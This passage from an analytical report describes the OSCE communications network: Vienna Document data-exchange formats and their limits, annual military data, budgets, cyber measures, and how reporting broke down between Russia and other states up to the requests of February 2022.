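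These figures come from the 1992 edition, and states have changed parts of the document since. The Joint Chiefs of Staff confirm that the 1999 edition kept the quota of one visit for every 60 units and the maximum of 15. In 1992 a state had to report a temporary increase of more than 1,500 troops in an active combat unit, or more than 5,000 in a larger formation such as a division, but by 1999 these thresholds had dropped to 1,000 and 3,000. The 2011 edition changed some procedures for evaluation visits, and the OSCE names a list of topics that commanders may cover in their briefings as one of the improvements. The five-day and 48-hour deadlines may also have changed since 1992, so a ministry preparing a request now would have to work from the current text.

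### What a format cannot do

A state can fill in every field properly, send the form on time and still give false information. A watch officer or a computer program checks only whether the form is filled in properly, so testing the content takes a visit or some other source of information. At one visit for every 60 units, foreign teams see fewer than 2 per cent of a large army's units in a year, assuming they visit one unit each time. The hosts do not have to show them sensitive points or equipment, or the brigades under a division when a team visits its headquarters. The main protection against false data is that a government does not know which unit another state will choose to visit, though five days' notice leaves some time to move tanks between bases.

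A standard format also leaves room for different interpretations of what belongs in a category. The Joint Chiefs of Staff devote 22 pages to interpreting the terms of the 1999 edition. They tell American officers not to count tanks that are in museums, on static display or used as targets on firing ranges, because these are not part of a unit's own equipment. They count a vehicle with anti-tank missiles as a missile launcher only if it is not already on the list of armoured combat vehicles. These readings are sensible, but another government could fill in the same field differently in good faith, and the two totals would then not be comparable.

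New weapons are a harder case because, according to the guidance, each state has the sovereign right to decide whether a weapon is a new type or version. The United States bases its decision on a list of existing types attached to the CFE Treaty, and it does not treat a weapon as new merely because another state does. So two states might acquire the same vehicle, and only one might report it as new.

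Negotiators can deal with an ambiguity that they foresee. Some vehicles look like armoured personnel carriers but have a different interior, so the 1992 document gives these "look-alikes" their own category and requires a photograph of the inside that shows the difference. An agreement on AI chips would face a similar ambiguity whenever a manufacturer released a processor that did not fit the agreed categories, and its formats would be of little use until the states had decided how to count that processor.

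The format also cannot make a state answer. The network can deliver a request in seconds and copy it to every government, but the obligation to reply is political. If a state asks about unusual military activity and gets no answer within 48 hours, or an unsatisfactory one, it can request a meeting, as Austria did in 1991. The meeting can be with the other state alone or with all the participating States, and should take place within another 48 hours. The states involved have undertaken to attend a meeting of all the participating States, but the document sets no penalty for staying away. In later crises, some states did not answer requests.

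Some requests have no fixed deadline. After a hazardous military incident, such as an accident that a neighbour might mistake for an attack, an affected state may ask for clarification, and the 1992 document commits the other state to a "prompt response". It does not define "prompt", so the state that asked cannot say exactly when the other side's silence becomes a breach.

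## How annual military data are compiled and compared

The Vienna Document sets a deadline of 15 December for the annual exchange of military data, but asks only for a "prompt response" after a hazardous incident. Compiling the annual data is less straightforward, because officials have to decide which tanks and soldiers to count in each field. Officials in other states then have to work out whether a changed figure reflects a change in the army or in how it was counted.

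### What a state assembles

The first chapter of the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) lists the military data that states exchange each year. The 2011 edition, now in force, also covers this exchange in its first chapter, though some details may have changed.

Most of the data describe the army's chain of command. They cover formations (armies, corps and divisions) and units (brigades and regiments). Each entry lists the headquarters above it, so a reader can trace any brigade to the top of the army.

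States report the weapons of their land forces in seven categories, including tanks, helicopters, artillery of at least 100 millimetres and bridge-laying vehicles. For each air force wing or air regiment, they give the coordinates of the base and the number of combat aircraft and helicopters. They also report marine units based in the zone, but not warships.

A state counts only weapons that are "organic" to a unit, meaning part of its own equipment, so it does not count ten tanks that a brigade borrows for an exercise. For personnel, it reports the unit's "authorized" peacetime strength, which is the number of posts. If a brigade has 4,000 posts and 2,500 soldiers present, the state reports 4,000.

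States also report changes they expect in the coming year. If a state plans a large temporary increase in a unit's troops, it gives the purpose, dates, location and weapons involved. If the plan changes after the exchange, the state has to notify the others at least 42 days before the increase. In a separate list, each state gives the total number of each type of weapon it plans to deploy and explains how far the new weapons will replace older ones. It also has to say which units will receive them, but only "whenever possible".

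Even the main figures are partly a forecast, because they describe the forces on 1 January but are due 17 days earlier. If a factory delivers tanks late over Christmas, a return prepared in good faith can be wrong on the day it takes effect.

A state with no forces to report must tell the other states so. Otherwise, they could not know whether it had nothing to report or had failed to submit its report.

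### One army in several data sets

A ministry may have to report the same brigade in more than one exchange. Besides the Vienna Document exchange, the OSCE has a Global Exchange of Military Information, due on 30 April. Glod's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025) dates it to 1994 and notes that it covers a wider area than the Vienna Document. States report their forces worldwide, including the total number of weapons in each category.

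Parties to the CFE Treaty also exchanged data on their forces between the Atlantic and the Urals. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, counted 30 parties to the treaty and 56 states in the Vienna Document. A wrong figure could matter more under the treaty because its limits were legally binding. This exchange has largely ended. Russia left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

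While the CFE Treaty operated, an American tank brigade in Germany belonged in all three data sets. A brigade in Texas belonged only in the worldwide exchange. A Swedish brigade in Sweden belonged in the Vienna Document and worldwide exchanges but not in the CFE data, because Sweden was not a party to the treaty.

Totals can therefore differ even when all of them are correct. Suppose an army has 300 tanks: 180 in combat brigades in Europe, 60 in European depots that belong to no brigade or division, and 60 overseas. It would report 180 under the Vienna Document and 300 in the worldwide exchange. Helicopter totals can also differ, because the CFE Treaty limited only attack helicopters, while the Vienna Document covers every type in the reported units.

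The worldwide figures are also valid as of 1 January, but states have until the end of April to prepare them. States can therefore report actual figures for that date in the April return, rather than the ministry's expected figures, which they use in the December return.

### From paper to the network

States used to deliver the data in person. The OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*, written when there were 56 participating States, describes officials gathering in Vienna each year in mid-December for the exchange. Meeting made sense because the data were bulky and everyone needed them on the same day. In December 2009, the United States submitted its data under a numbered diplomatic note, according to the US Mission to the OSCE's *OSCE/FSC* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable.

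Electronic files were used long before they became the official means of delivery. The 1992 experiment with automatic data exchange was an early step, and von Arx mentions a 2001 decision on electronic distribution. Electronic distribution could still involve a physical disk, as with the American CD-ROM of December 2002.

The main change came on 16 November 2022, when the Forum for Security Co-operation adopted OSCE's *Electronic Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2022). Each state committed to submit its official data through the network, starting with the exchange due that December. The same rule applied to the worldwide exchange from April 2023.

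A state now attaches its data to a notification in format F41, addressed to all the other states and the Conflict Prevention Centre. There are three parts:

- a diplomatic note or letter, printed and then scanned, certifying that the data are authentic;
- the official submission as a PDF, which people can read;
- DAT files, which contain the same data in agreed structures that software can read.

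The file names contain the country code, the year and the notification number, so a program can sort the files without opening them. To correct a mistake, the state sends another F41 notification that describes the change and includes new PDF and DAT files.

A PDF and a DAT file could contain different figures, for example if an official corrects only one of them. The Forum's decision does not cover this case, but it calls the PDF the official submission and the DAT files "supporting", which suggests that the PDF would prevail. However, software would normally read the DAT file, so an analyst could use a figure that the government never officially declared.

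Someone still has to print and scan the covering letter, and states can ask for paper copies of submissions. The Conflict Prevention Centre provides equipment in Vienna that delegations can use to prepare, scan and send their data, which helps a government whose station at home is not working.

### The application for submitting data

By 2019, states were using software called Automated Data Systems (ADS) to prepare their returns. According to the OSCE's *Conflict Prevention Centre's Support for the Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2019), ADS generated returns for the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty, the worldwide exchange and a regional arms control agreement for the former Yugoslavia. An official could presumably use at least some of a brigade's data in more than one return, although the different rules still required separate returns.

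The 2019 decision required ADS or any replacement to let users edit, view and print the data, and produce DAT files, PDFs or paper copies. The program also had to work with the Integrated Notification Application, the network's software for formal messages. But it had to remain usable on its own, because some ministries might not allow it on certain computers for security reasons. In such a ministry, an official could prepare the return on a separate computer and carry the finished files to the network's station.

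States test their DAT files before the deadline at an annual workshop, which they can attend in Vienna or remotely. Experts help them check that the files are "data-consistent", a term the OSCE does not define in its decisions. A consistency check might find a brigade assigned to a division that does not exist, or a total that differs from the sum of its parts.

States probably still do the most laborious part of the exchange themselves. Large armed forces have their own systems for collecting the figures, such as the Pentagon's web-based Arms Control Enterprise System. Software can put those figures into the agreed structure, but officers still have to count the equipment and decide which category it belongs to.

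The OSCE's current overview mentions an application for annual force data but does not name it, so states may still use ADS or may have moved to a successor.

### The application for analysing data

The Conflict Prevention Centre can supply a composite set of the data from all the official returns on request. This saves a government from merging about 50 separate returns before comparing them, and gives small ministries access to much the same material as large ones.

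The Centre's own tool is iMARS, which is probably the network's analysis application. The OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes a new iMARS dashboard for managing the databases of exchanged military information. Since the first quarter of 2025, the Centre has been able to use the dashboard to update those databases in real time. The OSCE also extended iMARS to support the regional agreement for the former Yugoslavia.

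If the application's records are complete back to the network's first years, an analyst can follow a brigade through more than 30 years of moves, new equipment and cuts. But states delivered much of the early data on paper or disk, and the OSCE does not explain how this data was added to the database or whether any is missing.

The OSCE also has not published a list of the checks that iMARS runs. But any database can easily compare one year's figures with the next, and an invented example shows what such a comparison can reveal.

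### A comparison of two years

Suppose a program compares the number of tanks in each unit on 1 January 2025 and 1 January 2026. If the number has changed, the program looks for a notification or a deployment plan that explains it. If it finds neither, it flags the unit for an analyst.

| Unit | Tanks in 2025 | Tanks in 2026 | Explanation on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Tank Brigade | 90 | 120 | Plan to deploy 30 new tanks | No flag |
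| 2nd Tank Brigade | 90 | 60 | None | Flag |
| 3rd Mechanized Brigade | 30 | 60 | None | Flag |
| 4th Reconnaissance Regiment | 0 | 24 | None | Flag |

The program has flagged three of the four units, but the state may have followed all the rules. The 2nd Brigade has given 30 tanks to the 3rd. The Vienna Document's chapter on the annual exchange requires advance notice of certain increases in troops, but not of a permanent transfer of tanks between brigades. The state only has to report the new figures in its annual return.

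The 4th Regiment may have the same vehicles as before. The previous year, the ministry listed them as heavy armament combat vehicles, a separate category of armoured vehicle, but it now classifies them as battle tanks. The categories are similar enough that the CSCE asked for the same basic details about both in 1992. A program that also checked the figures for heavy armament combat vehicles would find 24 fewer of them and could correctly suggest that the vehicles had been reclassified.

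Even the 1st Brigade could cause a false alarm if the deployment plan gave only a national total of 30 new tanks, because the program could not determine which brigade was due to receive them.

It is better to keep the flag and show the analyst the matching loss beside it than to compare only totals for the whole army. Comparing totals would reduce these alarms, but it would also hide the transfer between the 2nd and 3rd Brigades, since one lost as many tanks as the other gained. If the 3rd Brigade were near a disputed border, a neighbour might especially want to know about those 30 tanks.

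In 2009, a disagreement arose over the location of some Russian equipment. Russia's data for the previous year had listed it in Ukraine because it belonged to Black Sea Fleet units based there, but according to the US Mission's cable, it was in Russia. The declared figures exceeded the fleet's limits by 18 armoured combat vehicles, six artillery pieces and two combat aircraft. Ukraine accepted the declaration as valid but proposed a new interpretation of the rules to cover units away from their main location. A program that compared the declared figures with the limits would have found 26 items too many in Ukraine, even though they were reportedly in Russia.

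Definitions can also hide real changes. The brigade with 4,000 posts and 2,500 soldiers could call up 1,500 more without exceeding its reported strength. Its government would not have to give notice of the increase under this chapter, and the brigade's personnel figure in the next exchange would still be 4,000. A neighbour might care much more about those soldiers than about the reclassified vehicles in the 4th Regiment, but only the vehicles would show up in the comparison.

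To follow up a flag, an analyst therefore has to ask the other government or request an evaluation visit. A visit can establish how many tanks a brigade has that day, but it may not resolve whether a disputed vehicle is a tank, because the two sides may define the term differently.

### Reminders, late returns and missing data

The OSCE has separate reminder procedures for missed deadlines and for problems with the network connection. The *Mécanisme d'avertissement et de rappel révisé* (2002), which replaced a procedure from 1998, covers deadlines. The Conflict Prevention Centre reminds every state two months before its data are due. A state that misses the deadline has two weeks to explain why in writing and give a new date. If it does not, the chair of the Forum sends a reminder letter. After another four weeks without an explanation, the chair contacts the government directly.

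For the December exchange, the first reminder goes out in mid-October and the explanation is due by 29 December. Even if the chair sends the letter that day, direct contact doesn't follow until around 26 January. By then, the missing data should have been in effect for almost four weeks.

The newer procedure, in OSCE's *916th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019), is meant to keep states reachable. The Centre phones or otherwise speaks to a government if its main station has been disconnected for more than an hour during OSCE business hours, if the station keeps losing its connection, or if nobody can reach the government's contact points. The Centre also offers technical help.

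If the problem continues for two weeks without an explanation, the Centre informs the Forum's chair, who sends a letter within another two weeks. If the government still has not explained the problem four weeks after the letter, the chair contacts it directly. The whole process can take eight weeks, which is slow for a network meant to carry urgent messages, though the first call should resolve a simple fault much sooner.

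The 2019 procedure does not list late data as a reason for a reminder, and it does not repeal the 2002 procedure. Since 2022, however, the problems of late data and broken stations have overlapped, because a government with a broken station may also be unable to submit its annual data from home. Both procedures rely on explanations, help and some embarrassment, and neither includes a penalty.

The duty to report is still in force, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes the document as applying to all 57 participating States. The few published figures on compliance show that most states report on time. In December 2009, Russia and Tajikistan announced delays for "technical reasons", while Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan provided nothing. If every other state reported on time, 51 of 56 met the deadline.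 Glod reports that 52 of 57 did so in 2023, and that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan usually do not share their data.

Both figures are about 91 per cent, but they do not represent the same amount of information. Russia's data were late in 2009, and by 2023 Russia had stopped taking part. Counting states gives a return from Russia the same weight as one from a country with no army.

The count also misses cases where a state sends its data to only some of the others. The OSCE reports that the rate of exchange remained high in 2024, but that some states withheld their data from everyone and others from selected states. It does not publish the numbers. A table of submissions might record a government's return as on time even if the government withheld it from 16 of the 56 other states.

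## Who decides, who pays and how new uses are added

A government can withhold its own data, but it cannot change the network alone. The Forum for Security Co-operation decided by consensus to move the annual exchange onto the network in 2022. In the OSCE, consensus means that no participating State objects.

### The Forum, the experts and the operator

The Forum is one of the OSCE's two decision-making bodies, according to *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (Simonet, 2022). Delegates from all participating States decide there which agreements the network serves, which formats states use and what standards the equipment must meet. The other body, the Permanent Council, adopts the OSCE's budget, so the Forum can order an upgrade but cannot fund it.

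The Forum decided on the 2002 modernisation on 10 July, and the Permanent Council approved the money on 25 July in the OSCE's *Activities Relating to the Military Aspects of Security Supplementary Budget* (2002). The Council took the money from savings that a mid-year review had found elsewhere in the budget. The published decision does not include the amount. Approval took two weeks, probably because no government had to pay extra.

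Technical matters go to the Communications Group, an informal body under the Forum. Its members are experts from the national delegations, and according to the OSCE, they oversee the network. The Conflict Prevention Centre operates the network and chairs the group.

The Centre operates the network and also chairs the meetings of its own overseers. This is practical because its staff know the system best and any other chair would depend on their advice, but it is a weaker check than an independent chair would provide. A government with a serious complaint can still raise it in the Forum, where the Centre has no vote.

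### What the network costs

In the 1990s, governments generally bought their own stations and the Netherlands ran the central computer. Public sources do not show how much of the central cost the Dutch government paid itself. The OSCE now pays for the team in Vienna that runs the network from its common budget.

Each state pays an agreed share of that budget, called an "assessed contribution". Small countries pay much less than large ones for the same central service. The 27 members of the European Union now pay almost 60 per cent of the total. In 2003, half of each contribution was due in January and the rest by April. States had paid 98 per cent by the end of that year, according to the OSCE's *Financial Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2003* (2004).

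The OSCE's *Approval of the 2021 Unified Budget* (2021) contains the last separate figure for the network's team. The Communications and Technology Unit received €633,900 and had four posts: a chief, a network management officer, an assistant and a technology officer on loan from a government. Its funding was less than half a per cent of the OSCE's €138.2 million budget, or about €11,100 per participating State.

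The full cost is higher because the unit's budget excludes the salaries of national officials who use the network, and probably also the price of their stations. Covering one desk at all hours takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so a government that staffed a desk only for the network would spend many times €11,100. Most governments can avoid this by giving the job to duty officers who also handle other emergencies.

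The OSCE's 2026 budget no longer has a separate line for the network. *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2026) lists the network's staff under a larger service that also supports the Forum and the OSCE's field operations. That service received €2,047,400, about 19 per cent less than the 2021 total of €2,514,800 for the three units it appears to have replaced. Part of the drop comes from moving some posts to other units.

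Three posts in the new service have "network" in their titles. One is for an officer who also works on confidence-building measures, and the other two are for assistants. The post of chief of the old unit is no longer listed. The number of duty officers in the wider service fell from six to three, too few to cover every hour on their own. The budget does not show whether those officers monitor the network, but the specialist team has lost seniority since 2021.

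### How other agreements came onto the network

The 1990 rules already let states agree to use the network for purposes beyond the Vienna Document. The CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty were easy to add because all their parties were participating States and their supervisory bodies met in Vienna. The OSCE's financial report for 2003 lists both bodies as "OSCE related".

In October 1999 the Forum adopted a document on the network. It included a procedure under which the Forum would consider proposals from other OSCE-related bodies to make more use of the network.

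One such proposal concerned an agreement on naval confidence-building measures in the Black Sea. The Vienna Document's annual exchange leaves out warships, so the coastal states had good reason to have a separate agreement about their navies. The decision, published by the OSCE (2012), is less than a page long and records four steps:

1. The chair of the Black Sea agreement asked to use the Integrated Notification Application, the network's software for formal messages.
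2. The Forum considered the request under the 1999 procedure and approved it on 26 September 2012.
3. The Forum gave the technical work to the Communications Group.
4. It made that work "contingent upon the receipt of the necessary resources".

The six coastal states thus needed the consent of 50 other governments to send messages mainly to one another. This requirement seems reasonable because they were asking to use software and staff that all 56 states shared. The other governments gave up very little by consenting, since they did not have to join the Black Sea agreement. Its members could still decide for themselves what to notify.

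The fourth step only partly settled the request. The Forum named no sum, payer or deadline, so its approval did not guarantee that anybody would do the work. The decision also does not show whether or when the first Black Sea notification went over the network. Still, the coastal states had avoided building their own system, and the remaining work was probably modest, mainly adding new formats to an existing program.

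### The cyber measures

The Permanent Council added cybersecurity to the network's uses in steps described in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States* (Radicevic, 2018). In April 2012 it set up a working group on measures to reduce the risk of conflict from cyber incidents. The Council adopted a first set of measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016 through Decision 1202, for a total of sixteen.

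The network appears in measure 10, part of the first set, which Decision 1202 repeated. The text, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, commits states to "voluntarily exchange views" through OSCE platforms, including the network, "subject to the relevant OSCE decision". The Permanent Council had therefore named the network as a possible channel, but opening it to cyber messages took a separate decision. Decision 1202 also limited help from the Secretariat's department for transnational threats, which was to assist states on request and "within available resources", according to the OSCE (2016). As with the Black Sea agreement, the states approved a new use without promising new money.

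The necessary permission evidently followed, because the OSCE now says the network plays "a crucial role" in cyber notifications. The stations in cybersecurity agencies matter for these notifications because a warning about an attack on a power grid is of little use if it reaches only an arms control office.

Some of the measures suit the network's routine traffic. Under measure 8, each state names a contact point, updates the details every year and reports changes within 30 days. Others are for emergencies. Radicevic describes measures 3, 8 and 13 as a crisis consultation mechanism in which states agree to consult, name the people who will do so, and give them a secure channel.

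Radicevic illustrates this with an attack on one country's energy system. Investigators find an unusual amount of traffic coming from a second country. Its government is the obvious suspect, though criminals or a third government may have routed the attack through computers there. The two contact points can exchange technical evidence and ask each other for help before either government accuses the other in public.

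The example depends on the second government wanting to help. If it ordered the attack, it can deny involvement over a secure channel as easily as in public. Radicevic accepts that the measures cannot prevent a deliberate attack. They are more useful when a government is wrongly suspected and can provide evidence quickly.

The cyber measures are also voluntary. In 2017, 91 per cent of participating States were carrying out at least one, but only about 40 per cent were carrying out the average measure. A government that asks about a cyber incident cannot rely on a reply deadline like the Vienna Document's 48 hours. The stations also use the ordinary internet, so an attack that cut a country's connections could cut off its station just when it needed to ask for an explanation.

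The OSCE's overview does not give the types or number of cyber messages that states send. They might be mostly contact details and tests, or they might include questions about real attacks. Only questions about real attacks would show that the network works as a cyber crisis channel.

### What a veto protects

Consensus makes it easier for rivals to share a system. A government that installs a station in its defence ministry knows that the others cannot vote to use the network for something it opposes, and it has a say over the formats it must fill in. Without consensus, states outside NATO would have had more reason to worry about joining.

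The network has changed despite the rule. The Forum's 2022 decision on the annual exchange came nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It reduced paperwork for every delegation and gave no side a military advantage. This is good evidence that hostile governments can still agree on technical changes, though a change that clearly benefited some states at the expense of others would be a harder test.

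Agreeing on funding has been harder. The Permanent Council did not approve the 2021 budget until August of that year, and it did not adopt another until March 2026. In the meantime, the OSCE ran on monthly instalments based on the last approved budget, which *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026) calls "provisional twelfths".

The budget disputes were about other OSCE work, not the network. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026) that Russia blocked budgets mainly over the OSCE's human rights office, which also observes elections. Armenia and Azerbaijan used their vetoes in a dispute over the OSCE bodies created to deal with the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. Azerbaijan wanted these bodies removed from the budget, while Armenia wanted to keep them until the two countries had made peace.

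The United States then demanded a cut of more than 10 per cent and threatened to leave. It wanted the OSCE to "revert to its core functions", according to The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026). A secure channel for military data is arguably one of those functions. But the network shared a budget with the activities that governments disputed, so they could not delay funding for election observers without also delaying it for the network.

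### Five years on monthly instalments

The network kept running mainly because, under the OSCE's rules, no state could stop the old budget from continuing month by month, even though any state could block a new one. The rules therefore protected existing services much better than new ones. The OSCE could keep paying the team's salaries, but it would have had difficulty fitting a large purchase of new equipment into instalments based on 2021 spending.

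Rising prices also reduced what the instalments could buy. By December 2024 the OSCE was about to end a year in deficit for the first time. Twelve days before the year ended, the Permanent Council approved the *2024 Additional Provisional Expenditure Authorization* (2024), which provided an extra €578,100 from an earlier surplus. This was less than the network's unit had received for 2021, but it still needed the consent of all 57 states. Russia said that one reason it had not objected was to spare the new Secretary General a difficult start.

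None of the extra money went to the Conflict Prevention Centre, so the Centre had presumably stayed within its allowance. It may have done so by leaving posts empty or postponing work on its systems. The EU members noted that parts of the OSCE had made "sometimes drastic" savings, but they did not mention the network.

The deadlock ended on 19 March 2026, when governments approved a budget of €123.1 million, 10.9 per cent below that of 2021. The Secretariat's share, excluding language, computing and mission support services, fell by 9.1 per cent (Italian Delegation to the OSCE, *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved*, 2026). More than 100 of the OSCE's roughly 2,000 staff had to leave, according to the OSCE (2026). Governments also introduced the new arrangement for the network's staff with this budget, restoring secure funding for a smaller team.

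Kantaria argued in October 2026 that the same deadlock could happen again because the veto remained. But on 27 November the OSCE (2026) announced consensus on the 2027 budget, more than a month before the year began. According to *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро* (Мамров, 2026), the Russian envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, put the budget at €123.2 million, 0.1 per cent more than in 2026. He said Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its comments, and that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level.

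The same 57 governments agreed the 2027 budget on time, which weakens the case that consensus is unworkable. But they did so by leaving the total almost unchanged and meeting some of Russia's concerns about institutions unrelated to the network. A proposal to replace all the encryption devices, for instance, would need more money, and any government with an unrelated grievance could withhold its consent until that grievance was addressed.

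Kantaria recommends more voluntary contributions, with fewer donor conditions on how the OSCE spends them. A few governments could easily afford the network, given what its unit cost in 2021. However, the other states would then depend on those donors, much as they depended on the Netherlands until 2001. Kantaria also opposes suspending states that block decisions, because the OSCE would lose its value as a place for dialogue. The loss to the network would be more direct, because a suspended state might stop sending its notifications.

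A separate budget for the network would keep it out of disputes over election observers. It would also make the network an easier target, because a government that wanted to disrupt military transparency could block that budget alone. Under either arrangement, the safest feature of the present system is that the last budget continues automatically. If a state vetoes the budget for 2028, the team in Vienna should still receive monthly instalments based on the 2027 budget.

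## What happened when states stopped reporting

Monthly instalments can keep the network running, but governments can still choose not to send anything over it. Russia last sent the other states its annual data under the Vienna Document in December 2021, ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

An exchange of information between states can fail in three ways. The channel can break, a state can stay connected but send nothing, or a state can send a message that misleads the others.

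### Broken channels, silence and misleading messages

There is little sign that the channel itself has failed. The only documented interruption of the whole network was in 2001, when the server moved from the Netherlands to Vienna. The OSCE, which runs the network, calls it "highly reliable", and events in February 2022 support that assessment. Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Lithuania sent Belarus a formal request about military activity, and Belarus answered within the 48 hours allowed. Public sources do not show whether Ukraine's stations stayed online once the invasion began.

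Silence is much more common, and it started long before the war. According to the US State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025), Uzbekistan has not sent annual data since February 2003, when its submission was almost two months late. Kyrgyzstan last sent data for 2014. The State Department attributes both cases mainly to a lack of knowledge and capacity, and it has offered both governments help. That explanation may be generous to Uzbekistan, which hosted an exercise with India in April 2024 but notified no exercises that year. Even a small ministry that struggles to count every brigade should be able to fill in one form about an exercise.

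Misleading messages are the hardest to prove. In September 2025 Oleg Bushuev, the deputy head of Russia's arms control delegation, accused Poland of misleading the OSCE by reporting around 8,000 troops for an exercise called Iron Defender (*Statement by Mr. Oleg Bushuev*, 2025). A Polish deputy defence minister had told journalists that about 30,000 were taking part. If both figures count the same thing, Poland understated the exercise by almost three quarters and put it below the 9,000 troops at which notification becomes compulsory. But the minister may have counted everybody involved over several weeks, and the official figure may cover only one part of the exercise. Bushuev did not explain how Poland calculated either figure, so his accusation proves little.

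A much clearer case is Russia's own message of 14 February 2022, which denied any significant military activity ten days before the invasion.

### How the reporting ended

Russia and the NATO states left or suspended their agreements over a period of more than 16 years. Most of the dates below come from Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, and the year Russia left Open Skies comes from NATO.

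| Date | What happened | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Russia suspended the CFE Treaty | Russia's reporting under the treaty |
| 2020 | The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty | Messages about flights involving the United States |
| 2021 | Russia withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty | Messages about flights involving Russia |
| January 2022 | Russia stopped accepting Vienna Document inspections and visits, citing COVID-19 | Checks on Russia's declared data |
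| December 2022 | Russia sent no annual data under the Vienna Document | Yearly figures on Russian forces |
| 2023 | Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty, and the NATO members suspended it | The remaining exchange of treaty data |
| May 2024 | Belarus suspended the CFE Treaty | Belarusian data under the treaty |

Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty in 2007 did less damage than it might have, because the agreements overlapped and the same brigade could appear in several data sets. Russia kept sending annual data under the Vienna Document for another 14 years. Bushuev notes that the CFE Treaty required more detail, so the other states did lose some information, but they could still follow most of the same brigades from year to year.

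The United States and Russia, the two largest military powers in the Open Skies Treaty, both left it. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a June 2020 article from the Federation of American Scientists, already counted the American withdrawal among the Trump administration's breaks with arms control. The treaty continued among the remaining parties, which still had to notify one another of their flights. Neither exit affected the two countries' commitments under the Vienna Document.

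Russia began withdrawing from the CFE Treaty in May 2023, and the withdrawal took effect that November. It changed little in practice because Russia had suspended the treaty long before. The NATO members' response stopped more traffic, since they had kept exchanging treaty data with one another and with the other parties.

The end of Russian data under the Vienna Document mattered most, because no other regular exchange provided the same information. Russia announced the decision in a letter to the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) describes the letter and dates it to 16 January 2022, but the letter concerns the data for 2023, so the year is evidently a misprint for 2023.

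Russia's reasons were that Czechia had suspended its own commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine had refused to take part in the exchange for 2023. Russia argued in the letter that any data it sent to the other states would also reach Czechia and Ukraine.

The practical point is hard to dispute, because Russia could leave Czechia off the list of recipients but could not stop Germany from passing on the file. A quarrel between two states can therefore lead one of them to stop reporting to everyone. Reciprocity is a weaker justification, because Russia withheld its data even from governments that were still sending it theirs. By February 2023, 50 states had reported on time and four others had reported late or announced a delay. Only Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had neither reported nor announced a delay.

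Ukraine was among the four, although Graef reports that it has since stopped taking part in the annual exchange too. A country under attack has an obvious reason not to tell the attacker where its brigades are. Russia has made a similar argument. In June 2025 Vladimir Kravchenko, a member of its delegation, claimed that Western states had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party" that used it for strikes (*Statement by Mr. Vladimir Kravchenko*, 2025). He offered no evidence, but the concern is easy to understand in wartime, because states take part in the annual exchange on the assumption that the recipients are not attacking the units listed.

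The OSCE's reminder procedure could do nothing about any of this. In May 2025 the Forum's Estonian chair sent Russia three letters asking why it had not provided its defence plans, worldwide military data or answers to a questionnaire. Russia replied to all three letters. Under the procedure, the chair asks a late state for an explanation, so Russia could comply fully and still send no data.

### How one state questions another's troop movements

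The Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities covers "militarily significant" unscheduled movements outside a force's normal peacetime locations. The basic steps are still the ones Austria used in 1991. One state sends a request, the other has 48 hours to reply, and a meeting can follow if the reply is unsatisfactory or does not come. In the 2011 edition, the request uses format F10, and there can be two meetings. The OSCE's chair convenes the first, between the two states and any other concerned states. The second is a joint meeting of the Forum and the Permanent Council, which can recommend that a government withdraw its troops but cannot order it to.

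States had used the procedure in several crises before 2021. Simonet records that Belarus used it in April 1999 to question seven countries about NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and received answers. Georgia and Russia both invoked it in 2008 after an incident involving a drone over Abkhazia. They attended three meetings on 4 June and went to war in August. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, states invoked the procedure 18 times. Ukraine also invited foreign observers under a related provision. Thirty countries sent a total of 56 people, who could not get into Crimea.

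The 2008 war started a debate about whether the Vienna Document was only a "good weather" instrument, useful when no state meant harm. The events of 2021 and 2022 were a much harder test of the document.

### The requests of April 2021 and February 2022

In April 2021 Russia was massing troops near the Ukrainian border, and Ukraine asked for an explanation. Russia refused, saying it had no obligation to give one. According to Ukrinform's *Escalation in eastern Ukraine*, the OSCE's Swedish chair convened a meeting on 10 April, and a joint meeting of the Forum and the Permanent Council followed on 14 April. The states there called on Russia to de-escalate.

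Russia still complied with part of the Vienna Document at this stage. Rosa Hernández notes that it let Swiss inspectors visit the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, both near Ukraine. An inspection shows what is in an area on particular days, whereas answering Ukraine would have committed Russia to an account of the troops' purpose.

In February 2022, four countries used the procedure against two others, starting with the Baltic states. *Baltic nations launch OSCE appeal over Russia-Belarus drill* (Defense News, 2022) reports that around noon on 9 February they asked Belarus about Union Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia due to start the next day. Lithuania sent the request on behalf of all three. The request had a notification number and used format F10, so it almost certainly went over the network.

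Belarus replied on time, but the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence complained that the reply did not give the number of troops, the types of weapons or the date when the Russian units would go home. Those were the main things the Baltic states wanted to know.

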